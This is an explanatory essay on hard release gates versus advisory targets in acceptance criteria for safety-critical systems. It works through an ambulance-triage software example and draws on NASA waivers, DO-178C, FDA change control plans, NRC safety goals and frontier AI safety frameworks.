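# Hard release gates and advisory targets in acceptance criteria for safety-critical AI systems

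## What makes a release criterion a gate or a target

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do damage on a similar scale. Before releasing such a system, an organisation normally checks it against acceptance criteria, which are conditions it wrote down beforehand. Makers of aircraft, reactors, pacemakers and self-driving cars all use some version of these criteria. Since 2023, several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published versions of their own.

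Release criteria differ in what happens when a system doesn't meet them. If the system fails a hard gate, the release stops unless a named authority formally waives the gate. If it misses an advisory target, somebody has to report or explain the miss, but the release can still go ahead. Engineers and regulators disagree about which risks call for a gate and which for a target. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a fairly exact idea of what a criterion consists of, because two criteria can share every number and differ only in whether a failure stops the release.

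### The parts of a criterion

Suppose an ambulance service buys software that processes calls to its emergency line and flags those that need an ambulance. Flagged calls go straight to a dispatcher, and the other callers wait for a nurse to ring back. The service sets two criteria for release. The missed-emergency rate has to be below 1%, and the developer has to show this with 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate ought to be below 10%. The first criterion is a gate and the second an advisory target. Written out in full, they look like this:

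| Part | Gate: missed emergencies | Advisory target: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity measured | Of the calls that needed an ambulance, the share the software left unflagged | Of the calls that needed no ambulance, the share the software flagged |
| Threshold | Below 1% | Below 10% |
| Evidence required | Recorded calls whose outcome is known | The same calls |
| Decision rule | Pass only if the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is below 1% | Compare the observed rate with 10% |
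| Approving authority | The service's medical director | The service's medical director |
| Consequence of failure | No release, unless the director formally waives the gate | A written explanation, which the director weighs before deciding |

The table's other rows can change the verdict as easily as the threshold can. For example, "false-alarm rate" in the quantity row could also mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is a very different figure when emergencies are rare. If 500 calls in 10,000 need an ambulance, a false-alarm rate of 8% as the table defines it produces 760 false flags and at most 500 true ones, so most flags are wrong even though the software comfortably meets its target.

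The decision rule matters as much. If the software misses 8 of 1,000 real emergencies, the observed rate is 0.8%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, which is above the 1% limit, so the software fails. A rule that compared only the observed rate with 1% would pass it on the same calls. The stricter rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the software fails unless the developer can show that it misses few enough emergencies.

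The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which set the drafting rules for ISO and IEC standards, allow only objectively verifiable requirements. The 2018 edition (followed by a 2021 edition) rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong", so it would also rule out "The software shall rarely miss an emergency". It also forbids committees to specify a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time.

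The approving authority has up to three jobs: declaring a criterion met, granting a waiver, and accepting the risk that remains. In the ambulance example one person holds all three, which is convenient but may not be wise. NASA's waiver procedure, *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), separates them. There the approving authority is whoever oversees a requirement and may grant relief from it. By default this is the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, who delegates most such decisions to safety officials attached to each project but keeps a few areas, including nuclear flight safety and the rules for spacecraft that carry people. NASA's software rules also require the responsible manager to formally accept the risk of any departure. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their spokespersons, must agree to it. Astronauts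 can give that agreement, but future callers to an emergency line cannot, so the medical director accepts the risk on their behalf, which is a weaker arrangement.

### Why the number does not settle it

Of the table's six rows, only the bottom one makes one criterion a gate and the other a target. A service could apply the strict confidence rule in the left-hand column to a figure that it merely hopes to reach, so the rule alone does not make a criterion a gate.

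In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the same distinction for AI companies. A threshold can *determine* a decision, as the sole basis of a strict rule, or *inform* it, as one consideration among several. Their example of a risk threshold is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They recommend that such thresholds only inform decisions for now, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Used that way, the example would be an advisory target, even though "must not" makes it sound like a gate.

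Their examples from other fields show that crossing a numerical threshold can have different consequences. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", while one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Only the first threshold bars anything. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The model is not banned, but its provider takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

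Some consequences of crossing a threshold are weaker than a halt to the release but stronger than a note in the record. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company might have to notify its board, run further tests, or notify a regulator, who might hold a veto or have to give permission. Whether such a criterion is a gate depends on whether the release can proceed if nobody acts. The criterion is advisory if the company only has to notify its board, since it may release the system once it has sent the notice. Requiring the regulator's permission makes the criterion a gate, because the company cannot release the system if the regulator doesn't respond.

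### What happens when the software fails

The first version of the ambulance software misses 8 emergencies in 1,000 and fails the gate, so the release stops. The developer can improve the software and test it again, or test the same version on more calls, since its true miss rate could still be below 1%. If neither works, the developer can ask the medical director for a waiver or ask the service to change the rule. Until one of these succeeds, callers keep the service they had before.

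Software of this kind typically scores each call and flags those above a cutoff. The developer lowers the cutoff, which is an easy way to catch more emergencies. The second version misses only 3 emergencies in 1,000, so its highest plausible miss rate is about 0.8% and it passes the gate. But its false-alarm rate has risen from 8% to 14%, so it now misses the advisory target.

This time the target is advisory, so missing it does not automatically block the release. The developer reports the 14%, explains that it comes from the lower cutoff, estimates how much dispatcher time it will take up and how many ambulance trips it will waste, and proposes a date for bringing it down. The director then decides whether to approve the release. She may well approve it, but she may refuse if she thinks that crews sent out on false alarms will reach real patients late. If she refuses, she has to defend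 that judgement, whereas when the software fails the gate, she has to defend her decision only if she wants to let it through.

Pairing a gate on misses with only a target on false alarms also encourages the developer to accept more false alarms in order to reduce misses, and neither criterion sets a hard limit on how many. Software that flagged every call would miss no emergencies and pass the gate, but it would be useless. Under these two criteria, the director would learn of this only through the required explanation of the false alarms.

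### Shall, should and may

Standards writers use auxiliary verbs to show how binding a provision is. The best-known definitions are in Bradner's (1997) *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119), a three-page convention for the documents that specify how the internet works. ISO/IEC and NASA have their own definitions.

| Word | Bradner | ISO/IEC | NASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
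| shall | An absolute requirement | A requirement; anyone who departs from it cannot claim conformance | A mandatory action |
| should | There may be valid reasons to ignore it, after weighing the full implications | A recommendation; a particularly suitable course that need not exclude others | Good practice, recommended but not required |
| may | Truly optional | Permission | Permission or discretion |
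| must | The same as "shall" | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature | Not defined |

The three agree closely on "shall" but much less on "should". ISO/IEC treats a recommendation as little more than a good suggestion. Bradner is stricter, requiring that before anyone takes a different course, "the full implications must be understood and carefully weighed". This is close to how the ambulance service uses an advisory target, except that an engineer can satisfy Bradner's "should" privately, while an advisory target requires a report or explanation that somebody else can read.

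A "shall" alone is not a gate either. ISO/IEC state that a standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, and that the obligation comes from elsewhere, such as legislation or a contract that refers to it. A manufacturer who fails a "shall" loses the right to claim conformance, but this blocks a release only if a law, contract or company procedure makes conformance a condition of release. Bradner similarly cautions that the force of the words he defines depends on the standing of the document they appear in. If the ambulance service only writes "the missed-emergency rate shall be below 1%" in a specification, it has a requirement but no gate. The requirement becomes a gate when, under the service's release procedure, no version can go live without the medical director's signature, and she may not sign for a version that fails unless she formally waives the requirement.

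Non-binding content can also end up being treated as binding. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety in standards, warn that after an accident or a dispute a court might decide that a company should have known a standard's non-binding content and followed it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it is not. Bradner similarly advises writers to use the strong words sparingly, and to use "must" only where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm.

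### Waiver, relaxation and withdrawal of approval

People who complain that an organisation has "revoked" a gate may mean any of three acts, which have different effects on the next release and on systems already in use.

A waiver lets one release go ahead despite failing a gate, but the gate stays in force. The medical director might allow the first version of the software, with its 8 misses in 1,000, to run for ninety days in one district whose old system is about to shut down, on condition that a nurse listens to every unflagged call. The next version must still pass the 1% gate. NASA treats such requests as "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements", but the requester must identify the requirement, justify the departure, set out the change in risk to the public, the workforce, the crew and the mission, state whether and when the project will comply, and propose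 other ways to manage the risk. Relief takes effect only after the appropriate authorities approve the request and accept any added risk. NASA cannot waive outside regulations and must forward those requests to the federal, state or local agency concerned.

Other vocabularies divide waivers by timing. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces two entries from ISO 9000:2015, an international vocabulary of quality management. *Concession* is permission covering a product that does not conform to its requirements, while *Deviation permit* is permission given before the product is made. Both generally apply to a limited quantity or period and to a specific use. NASA's software engineering handbook similarly distinguishes deviations, granted before a project formally fixes a requirement, from waivers, granted afterward. It gives a practical reason not to grant either permanently, which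 is that engineers reuse software, sometimes in a more critical role, and can carry a shortcut that was tolerable on one mission into another along with the code.

A relaxation changes the rule itself for every later release. The most obvious example is raising the permitted miss rate from 1% to 2%, but a change to any row of the table can relax the rule. The service could lower the confidence level from 95% to 80%, leave calls in foreign languages out of the test set, or turn the gate into a target by rewriting its consequence. The threshold would still be "below 1%" in these last three cases, so a relaxation can be much harder to spot than a waiver, which identifies the requirement that the release fails.

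The line between a waiver and a relaxation is not always clear. NASA has a "generic" waiver that lets a field centre or a project replace specific software requirements with its own alternatives. If the waiver covers everything a centre builds, it works as a new rule there, and it is a relaxation if the new rule is weaker. NASA has also used the word "exception" for permanent relief from a requirement that does not apply to the case. NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of slides from the 2000s, adds that a requirement is not inapplicable because it is too hard, expensive or time-consuming. An exception in this sense removes no requirement that applied, whereas permanent relief on grounds of cost would be a relaxation even if it were called an exception.

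Withdrawing approval affects a system that is already in use. Suppose the second version of the ambulance software has run for six months when an audit finds that it misses 3% of strokes, which were rare in the test calls. The director withdraws her approval, and the service has to switch the software off or restrict it, perhaps to calls about injuries. The gate is unchanged, but the service is in effect enforcing it late, which is more disruptive than blocking the release because dispatchers have by then built their work around the software.

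### Safety case, residual risk and capability threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the ambulance software, it would contain the test results, the reasons for thinking the test calls resemble real ones, and an account of what happens to a caller the software misses. An authority can make an acceptable safety case a gate in its own right. It then decides by judging the argument rather than by checking any single figure.

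Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. If nurses ring back every unflagged caller within ten minutes, the residual risk is the harm patients suffer in those ten minutes, plus the emergencies the nurses also miss. The EU's AI Act, in a provision quoted by Koessler and colleagues, requires that the residual risk of a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable". The provision is binding but gives no numerical limit.

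A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. As Koessler and colleagues describe the arrangement, the developer may go ahead if the model stays below the threshold, and may still go ahead above it if adequate safeguards are in place. Whether there is a gate at all therefore depends on who decides that the safeguards are adequate and what happens if they are not.

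## The case for hard gates

The person who decides whether safeguards are adequate often works for the company that wants to release the system. Supporters of hard gates want to leave this person as little discretion as possible once the test results come in. Their case rests on incentives, the needs of people outside the company, and arithmetic.

### Deciding before the pressure arrives

When the ambulance service writes its 1% limit, nobody knows whether the software will meet it. The limit isn't causing anyone problems yet, so the people writing it can simply ask how many missed emergencies they would accept. A year later, the developer is behind schedule, the contract for the old system is about to end, and the software has missed 8 emergencies in 1,000, when it needed to miss 4 or fewer to pass. A delay would now definitely cause problems for people the medical director meets every week,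 while going ahead would somewhat raise the chance that a stranger waits too long for an ambulance. The observed rate of 0.8% is also below 1%, so anyone who wants a reason to approve the software can find one.

The gate doesn't remove this pressure, but somebody now has to request a waiver and get the director to sign it. The gate also keeps the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe.

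*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Kydland and Prescott, makes a more general version of this argument. In its example, a government does not want houses on a flood plain. If it decides case by case, people build there anyway, because they expect the government to find dams worth paying for once the houses exist. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the government ends up with unwanted houses and dams. If people had believed in a firm rule against dams, they would have built elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who expects the director to approve late and nearly safe software has less reason to look for dangerous misses early. A developer who believes the gate will hold will budget for more training calls at the start.

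The argument for committing to a gate early is weaker when whoever makes the commitment can also change it, as Anthropic could with its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. An early commitment still helps, because the company must then keep it, change it or break it. But this puts pressure on the company only if outsiders can tell which it has done.

### What outsiders can check and rely on

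An auditor can check the ambulance gate with the written criterion, the test results and the date the software went live. If the version with 8 misses is running without a signed waiver, the service has broken its own rule. The auditor doesn't have to understand the software or trust the director to see this. The target for false alarms is harder to audit. She can confirm that the developer wrote an explanation, but to judge whether 14% was acceptable, she would have to weigh the evidence again herself, probably with less information than the director had.

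Some gates are harder to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". The condition can block a release, so it is a gate, but "sufficiently" is the kind of word that ISO's drafting rules forbid, and an outsider cannot tell from test results whether a model has passed. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while methods for assessing these risks were still immature. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models instead calls for signatories to define measurable risk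 tiers. Auditors can check results against such tiers, but confirming that a miss rate is below 1% does not show that 1% is low enough.

Other people can also plan around a gate. In a week with 500 emergencies, software with a miss rate below 1% should leave fewer than 5 unflagged on average. The manager of the nurses who ring callers back can staff the desk for that number without seeing the test data. If the 1% were only a target, the next version might miss 3%, or 15 emergencies a week, and she would have to staff for the worse case or study every test report. Aviation relies heavily on this kind of assurance. An aircraft maker buys flight computers from a supplier, an airline buys the aircraft, and regulators abroad accept much of the first regulator's work, though few of them could repeat the tests.

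AI developers might rely on one another's gates too. A company that fears losing ground can more easily hold back a dangerous model if it believes its rivals would do the same. A rival's advisory target gives the company little reason to believe this, because the rival can miss the target and explain afterwards.

When people rely on a gate, relaxing it without telling them does more harm, because they have planned around the old rule. If the service began to tolerate 15 missed emergencies a week, the nurses' manager would still be staffing for 5. Whoever changes a gate therefore needs to tell the people who depend on it.

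### Why a good average does not excuse a bad failure

Suppose the service tests another version of the software on 20,000 real emergencies, this time separating callers who are fluent in the local language from those who are not.

| Callers | Emergencies | Missed | Miss rate | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence | Against a 1% gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | 19,000 | 95 | 0.5% | 0.6% | Pass |
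| Not fluent | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% | Fail |
| All callers | 20,000 | 155 | 0.8% | 0.9% | Pass |

This version passes a single gate on all callers but fails separate gates for the two groups, because it misses 6 in every 100 emergencies among people who struggle with the language.

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall rate = 0.95 × fluent rate + 0.05 × non-fluent rate

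With the fluent miss rate at 0.5%, the first term is 0.475%. This leaves 0.525 percentage points for the non-fluent group before the total reaches 1%, and dividing by 0.05 gives a non-fluent miss rate of 10.5%. Ignoring sampling error, the software could therefore miss one in ten of these callers' emergencies and still pass. If the developer lowers the fluent rate to 0.3%, the ceiling for the non-fluent group rises to 14.3%, so improving service for the majority allows the software to serve the minority worse. Smaller groups have even less protection: for a group that makes up 1% of emergencies, the ceiling is about 50% when the miss rate for everyone else is 0.5%.

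If an organisation combines speed, price and missed emergencies into one score, a fast and cheap system can still score well despite missing emergencies. Supporters of gates object that the people who gain and the people who lose are different. A stroke patient whose call the software missed gets nothing from the faster handling of somebody else's call. John Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that it doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons.

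Separate gates can also block an improvement. If the old service missed 8% of emergencies among non-fluent callers, a new version that misses 6% is better for them, even if it fails the gate. The director can handle this without going back to an average. She could approve the software for fluent callers only, or grant a temporary waiver on condition that a nurse listens to every unflagged call from non-fluent callers. Both options still treat the 6% miss rate as a problem that has to be fixed.

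### DO-178C and airborne software

DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, is the fullest working example of these ideas. The American aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published it in 2011. Before applying it, engineers assess how a software failure would affect the aircraft. The worst plausible outcome sets the software level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

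| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
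| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. Levels C and D require it only for quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans. Level A also requires it for many other checks, such as whether the requirements are accurate, the code complies with them, and the tests have covered the code.

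The last column of the table describes structural coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary, and the team has to find out which.

Level A demands the most thorough form, called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take a simplified rule for thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. The software may unlock them only if there is weight on the wheels, and either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads below 3 metres. Four tests are enough:

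| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Below 3 metres | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unlock |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay locked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay locked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Unlock |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, so they show that this condition can change the decision by itself. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the spinning wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the altimeter. At level B, the tests only have to make the whole decision come out both true and false. Two tests could do that, one with all three conditions true and one with only the weight condition false. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", both of those tests would still give the right result, but test 1 in the table would expose the mistake.

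DO-178C has no legal force of its own, but it works as a gate because aviation regulators accept it as a way of showing that software meets their rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats it as an acceptable method, though not the only one. The developer agrees a plan with the regulator early on, and at the end submits a summary that lists any departures from the plan and any known faults left in the software. If the developer has not met an objective, it can do the missing work, or it can propose another method and justify it. The alternative must still achieve what the objective was for, so accepting it is not a waiver. If the regulator rejects the alternative, the developer has not shown compliance, even with excellent results on the other 70 objectives, and the regulator does not certify the equipment or the aircraft that carries it.

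These objectives concern how people developed and checked the software, and meeting them does not establish a failure rate. RTCA cautions that safety engineers cannot convert a software level into a probability of failure. Regulators want catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. That is roughly 114,000 years, so no developer can demonstrate such a rate by running the software. Checking the process is a rather indirect substitute. Airliner software has a very good record, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to DO-178C, since nearly all manufacturers follow it and there is little to compare them with.

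A well-run process can also produce dangerous software if the requirements are wrong. After two 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about the aircraft in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had rated unintended activation of the flight-control function involved in the crashes as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly. Testing the code against its requirements would not have corrected that assumption.

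### Machine learning in aviation

Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. A DO-178C developer breaks a requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to some lines of code, but nobody can do that with "recognise a runway" when the network has learned the task from pictures. Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because the code that runs a network is largely repeated multiplication and addition. One picture may exercise nearly every line while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures.

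SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is a gap analysis of why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. SAE, an engineering standards organisation, has worked with EUROCAE since 2019 on a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that the draft was open for public comment in August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September. That same month, the joint committee told an FAA meeting that it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

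It missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Supporting material, worked use cases and a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

EUROCAE says a new approach is needed because AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This seems to misplace the problem, at least for a network that its developer has frozen before certification, which will normally give the same output for the same input. It is harder to establish what the network will do with inputs that nobody tested. Until regulators recognise a standard for establishing this, applicants have to negotiate their evidence case by case. Without an agreed gate, they still have to convince the regulator, but they have little idea in advance of what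 evidence will be enough.

### The FDA's change control plans

Medical AI is further complicated by manufacturers wanting to keep retraining it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the change reaches patients. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again each time. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaces the December 2024 edition. It also covers the changes that still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

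The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. It includes acceptance criteria for the tests, which the manufacturer fixes before retraining anything. In the December 2024 wording, the FDA asks manufacturers to commit to recording any unresolvable failure to meet these criteria, and states that the update then "will not be implemented". A manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Without that condition, it could keep testing until the update passed. A test that wrongly passes a bad update one time in twenty will pass it at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time.

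An update that fails the plan's acceptance criteria cannot ship under the plan, but the manufacturer can keep the existing version on the market, improve the update, or ask the FDA to review it in the ordinary way. If the manufacturer ships the update anyway, in breach of the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application, so the manufacturer cannot relax the gate on its own. In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that the guidance contains only non-binding recommendations and that manufacturers need not submit a plan. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, its criteria bind the manufacturer.

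Hard gates can keep a manufacturer from making a device more convenient at the expense of detection. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the update must reduce false alarms significantly while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original detects 92% and the margin is one percentage point. An update that halves the false alarms then fails if the evidence cannot rule out a sensitivity below 91%. In another example, from the FDA webinar, software that highlights possible cancers may become faster only if its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unhighlighted,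 stay above a preset level.

The FDA asks manufacturers to test updates against both the original device and the latest version, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82% without any of them failing.

The weak point is that the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA has approved the criteria but does not review each result before the update reaches hospitals. It relies on records that manufacturers must keep, so a dishonest or careless manufacturer could get a bad update to patients before anyone outside the company noticed.

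### Are gates too brittle?

Critics say that gates work badly in situations they were not written for. In an FDA example, the manufacturer of the patient monitor retrains its model and finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This new ability could save lives, but the manufacturer did not foresee it and has no criteria for it in the plan, so it cannot market the ability without another application.

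Gates can also turn small differences in test results into opposite release decisions. In the ambulance test, 4 misses in 1,000 calls pass and 5 fail, although a difference of one call gives the director very little evidence about the software. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the software will still fail a test of this size more than half the time. Adding gates makes a safe system more likely to fail. One with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent gates has only about a 35% chance of passing them all.

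Supporters of hard gates can accept all of this and reply that it is a reason to use fewer and better gates. With three such gates, the safe system's chance of passing rises to 73%. With 5,000 emergencies in the test instead of 1,000, the software with the 0.5% miss rate passes about 99% of the time. The ambulance service can make the test much less brittle by collecting more calls, which costs money but doesn't lower the standard.

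The advice to keep gates few applies mainly to measured results, and less to steps in a process, because luck plays a much larger part in a measured failure rate. DO-178C has 71 objectives, but most of them are tasks that a competent team can finish with effort, and a team that finds a gap in its reviews can close it before the regulator decides.

The other test of whether a gate is worth its brittleness is how severe the failure would be. RTCA requires nothing at level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and keeps its most expensive requirements for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The ambulance service reasoned similarly when it set a gate on missed emergencies and only a target on false alarms. If both had been gates, the first version would have failed on missed emergencies and the second on false alarms, so neither could have been released.

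## The case for advisory targets and judgement

Testing on more calls makes a gate less brittle, but it doesn't help if the gate measures the wrong thing. Suppose the ambulance service tests two new versions of its software on 1,000 emergencies each. Version A misses 12, all of them people with broken hips, who need an ambulance but can usually wait twenty minutes for a nurse to ring back. Version B misses 3, all of them cardiac arrests. Only version B passes the 1% gate, although most paramedics would much prefer version A.

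Supporters of advisory targets think mistakes like this are normal, because people have to write gates before anyone knows how the system will fail. They would make the miss rate a target and let the medical director weigh it against everything else she knows.

### Numbers that miss the point

The service could add a separate gate for cardiac arrests, but only because it now knows about the problem with them. The next version might fail with callers who whisper because there is a burglar in the house. A nurse who rings these callers back could notice the pattern long before the service had enough such calls to calculate a miss rate, and the director could refuse the version based on the nurse's report. Gates don't prevent the director from doing that, but it is hard to refuse software that has passed every agreed test when the developer has spent a year trying to pass them.

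Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attempts this kind of overall judgement in its Risk Reports. In the first, from February 2026, it assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems posed, given the models' capabilities and the safeguards in place. No single test can determine that risk, because a very capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them.

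However, an overall judgement can only include what its assessors thought to examine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic later realised that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised the real-world risk. It still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

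Another problem with numerical criteria is that people start aiming for the number itself. In the early 2000s, the British government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside. This was officially a target, but managers of services with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Calling a criterion advisory therefore does little to prevent gaming if people are still punished for missing it.

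People can also distort their priorities without falsifying anything. Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives an example from Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the drafting of the third version of the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Earlier versions required the company to meet a security standard for its more dangerous models. Staff concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated employees. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company could probably have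 met the looser one without the data limits.

### The NRC's safety goals

In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators decided not to use an unreliable number as a gate. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the decision to the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work out how safe a reactor should be. The NRC issued its first goals in 1983, evaluated them for about two years, and published the final version in 1986.

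The NRC set two numerical objectives. Under each, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to risks that people nearby already face.

| Risk from the plant | Compared with | Rough size of the existing risk, per person per year | 0.1% of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within about a mile | Prompt death from all other accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
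| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people within about ten miles | Death from cancer with any other cause | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

Like catastrophic failures of airliner software, these deaths would be too rare to measure by counting them. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, a risk at the first objective means one death every 2,000 years on average. Engineers therefore have to calculate the risk. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that the backup systems fail. Then they estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, and how many people would leave in time. Each step adds uncertainty, and these last estimates add a lot.

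The NRC therefore adopted benchmarks for events earlier in an accident. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage to the reactor core per year of operation. Later in the decade its staff began using a second benchmark, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate.

Multiplying each benchmark by the chance that such an accident kills a nearby resident gives a risk to compare with the original objective. If core damage gave a nearby resident a 2% chance of dying of cancer, a plant with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year would impose a yearly risk of 2 in a million, which is exactly the cancer objective. If a large early release gave a close neighbour a 5% chance of prompt death, a plant at the second benchmark would exactly meet the objective for prompt deaths. A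 plant that meets the benchmarks also meets the objectives as long as the true chances are lower than 2% and 5%.

The Commission did not turn the objectives into licensing requirements, mainly because engineers could not estimate the risks well enough. It said the objectives were no substitute for its existing regulations, which mostly require specific equipment and safety margins. An inspector can check these without knowing the probability of a meltdown.

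Later calculations suggest that the Commission was right to be cautious. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compares Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah, but recalculation made it only twice as likely. If a licence had depended on the figure, a plant might have failed one year and passed the next largely because of a recalculation. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric has proved much less reliable than predicted. Such errors are more worrying because they would let a dangerous plant pass.

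The goals did influence binding decisions. Travers says they mainly shaped the guidelines for analysing backfits, which are changes the NRC requires at already licensed plants. Before ordering one, the agency normally has to show that it would improve safety substantially and justify its cost, and the goals help it judge how much safety is enough. The owner of a plant that comfortably meets the goals therefore has a good argument against further spending.

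The NRC could also revise its goals without putting anyone's licence in doubt. In *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Callan (1998) presented the agency staff's possible changes, including a clearer account of the goals' intended role in regulation. The NRC's experience supports using goals for risks that nobody can calculate precisely. But every plant still had to comply with the regulations, so this experience provides little evidence about whether an industry with few binding rules could rely on goals alone.

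### Declaring a threshold crossed

A gate works only if somebody is willing to say that a system has failed it. A count of missed calls leaves little room for argument. But many AI gates depend on a capability threshold, and the developer has to judge whether its own model has reached it.

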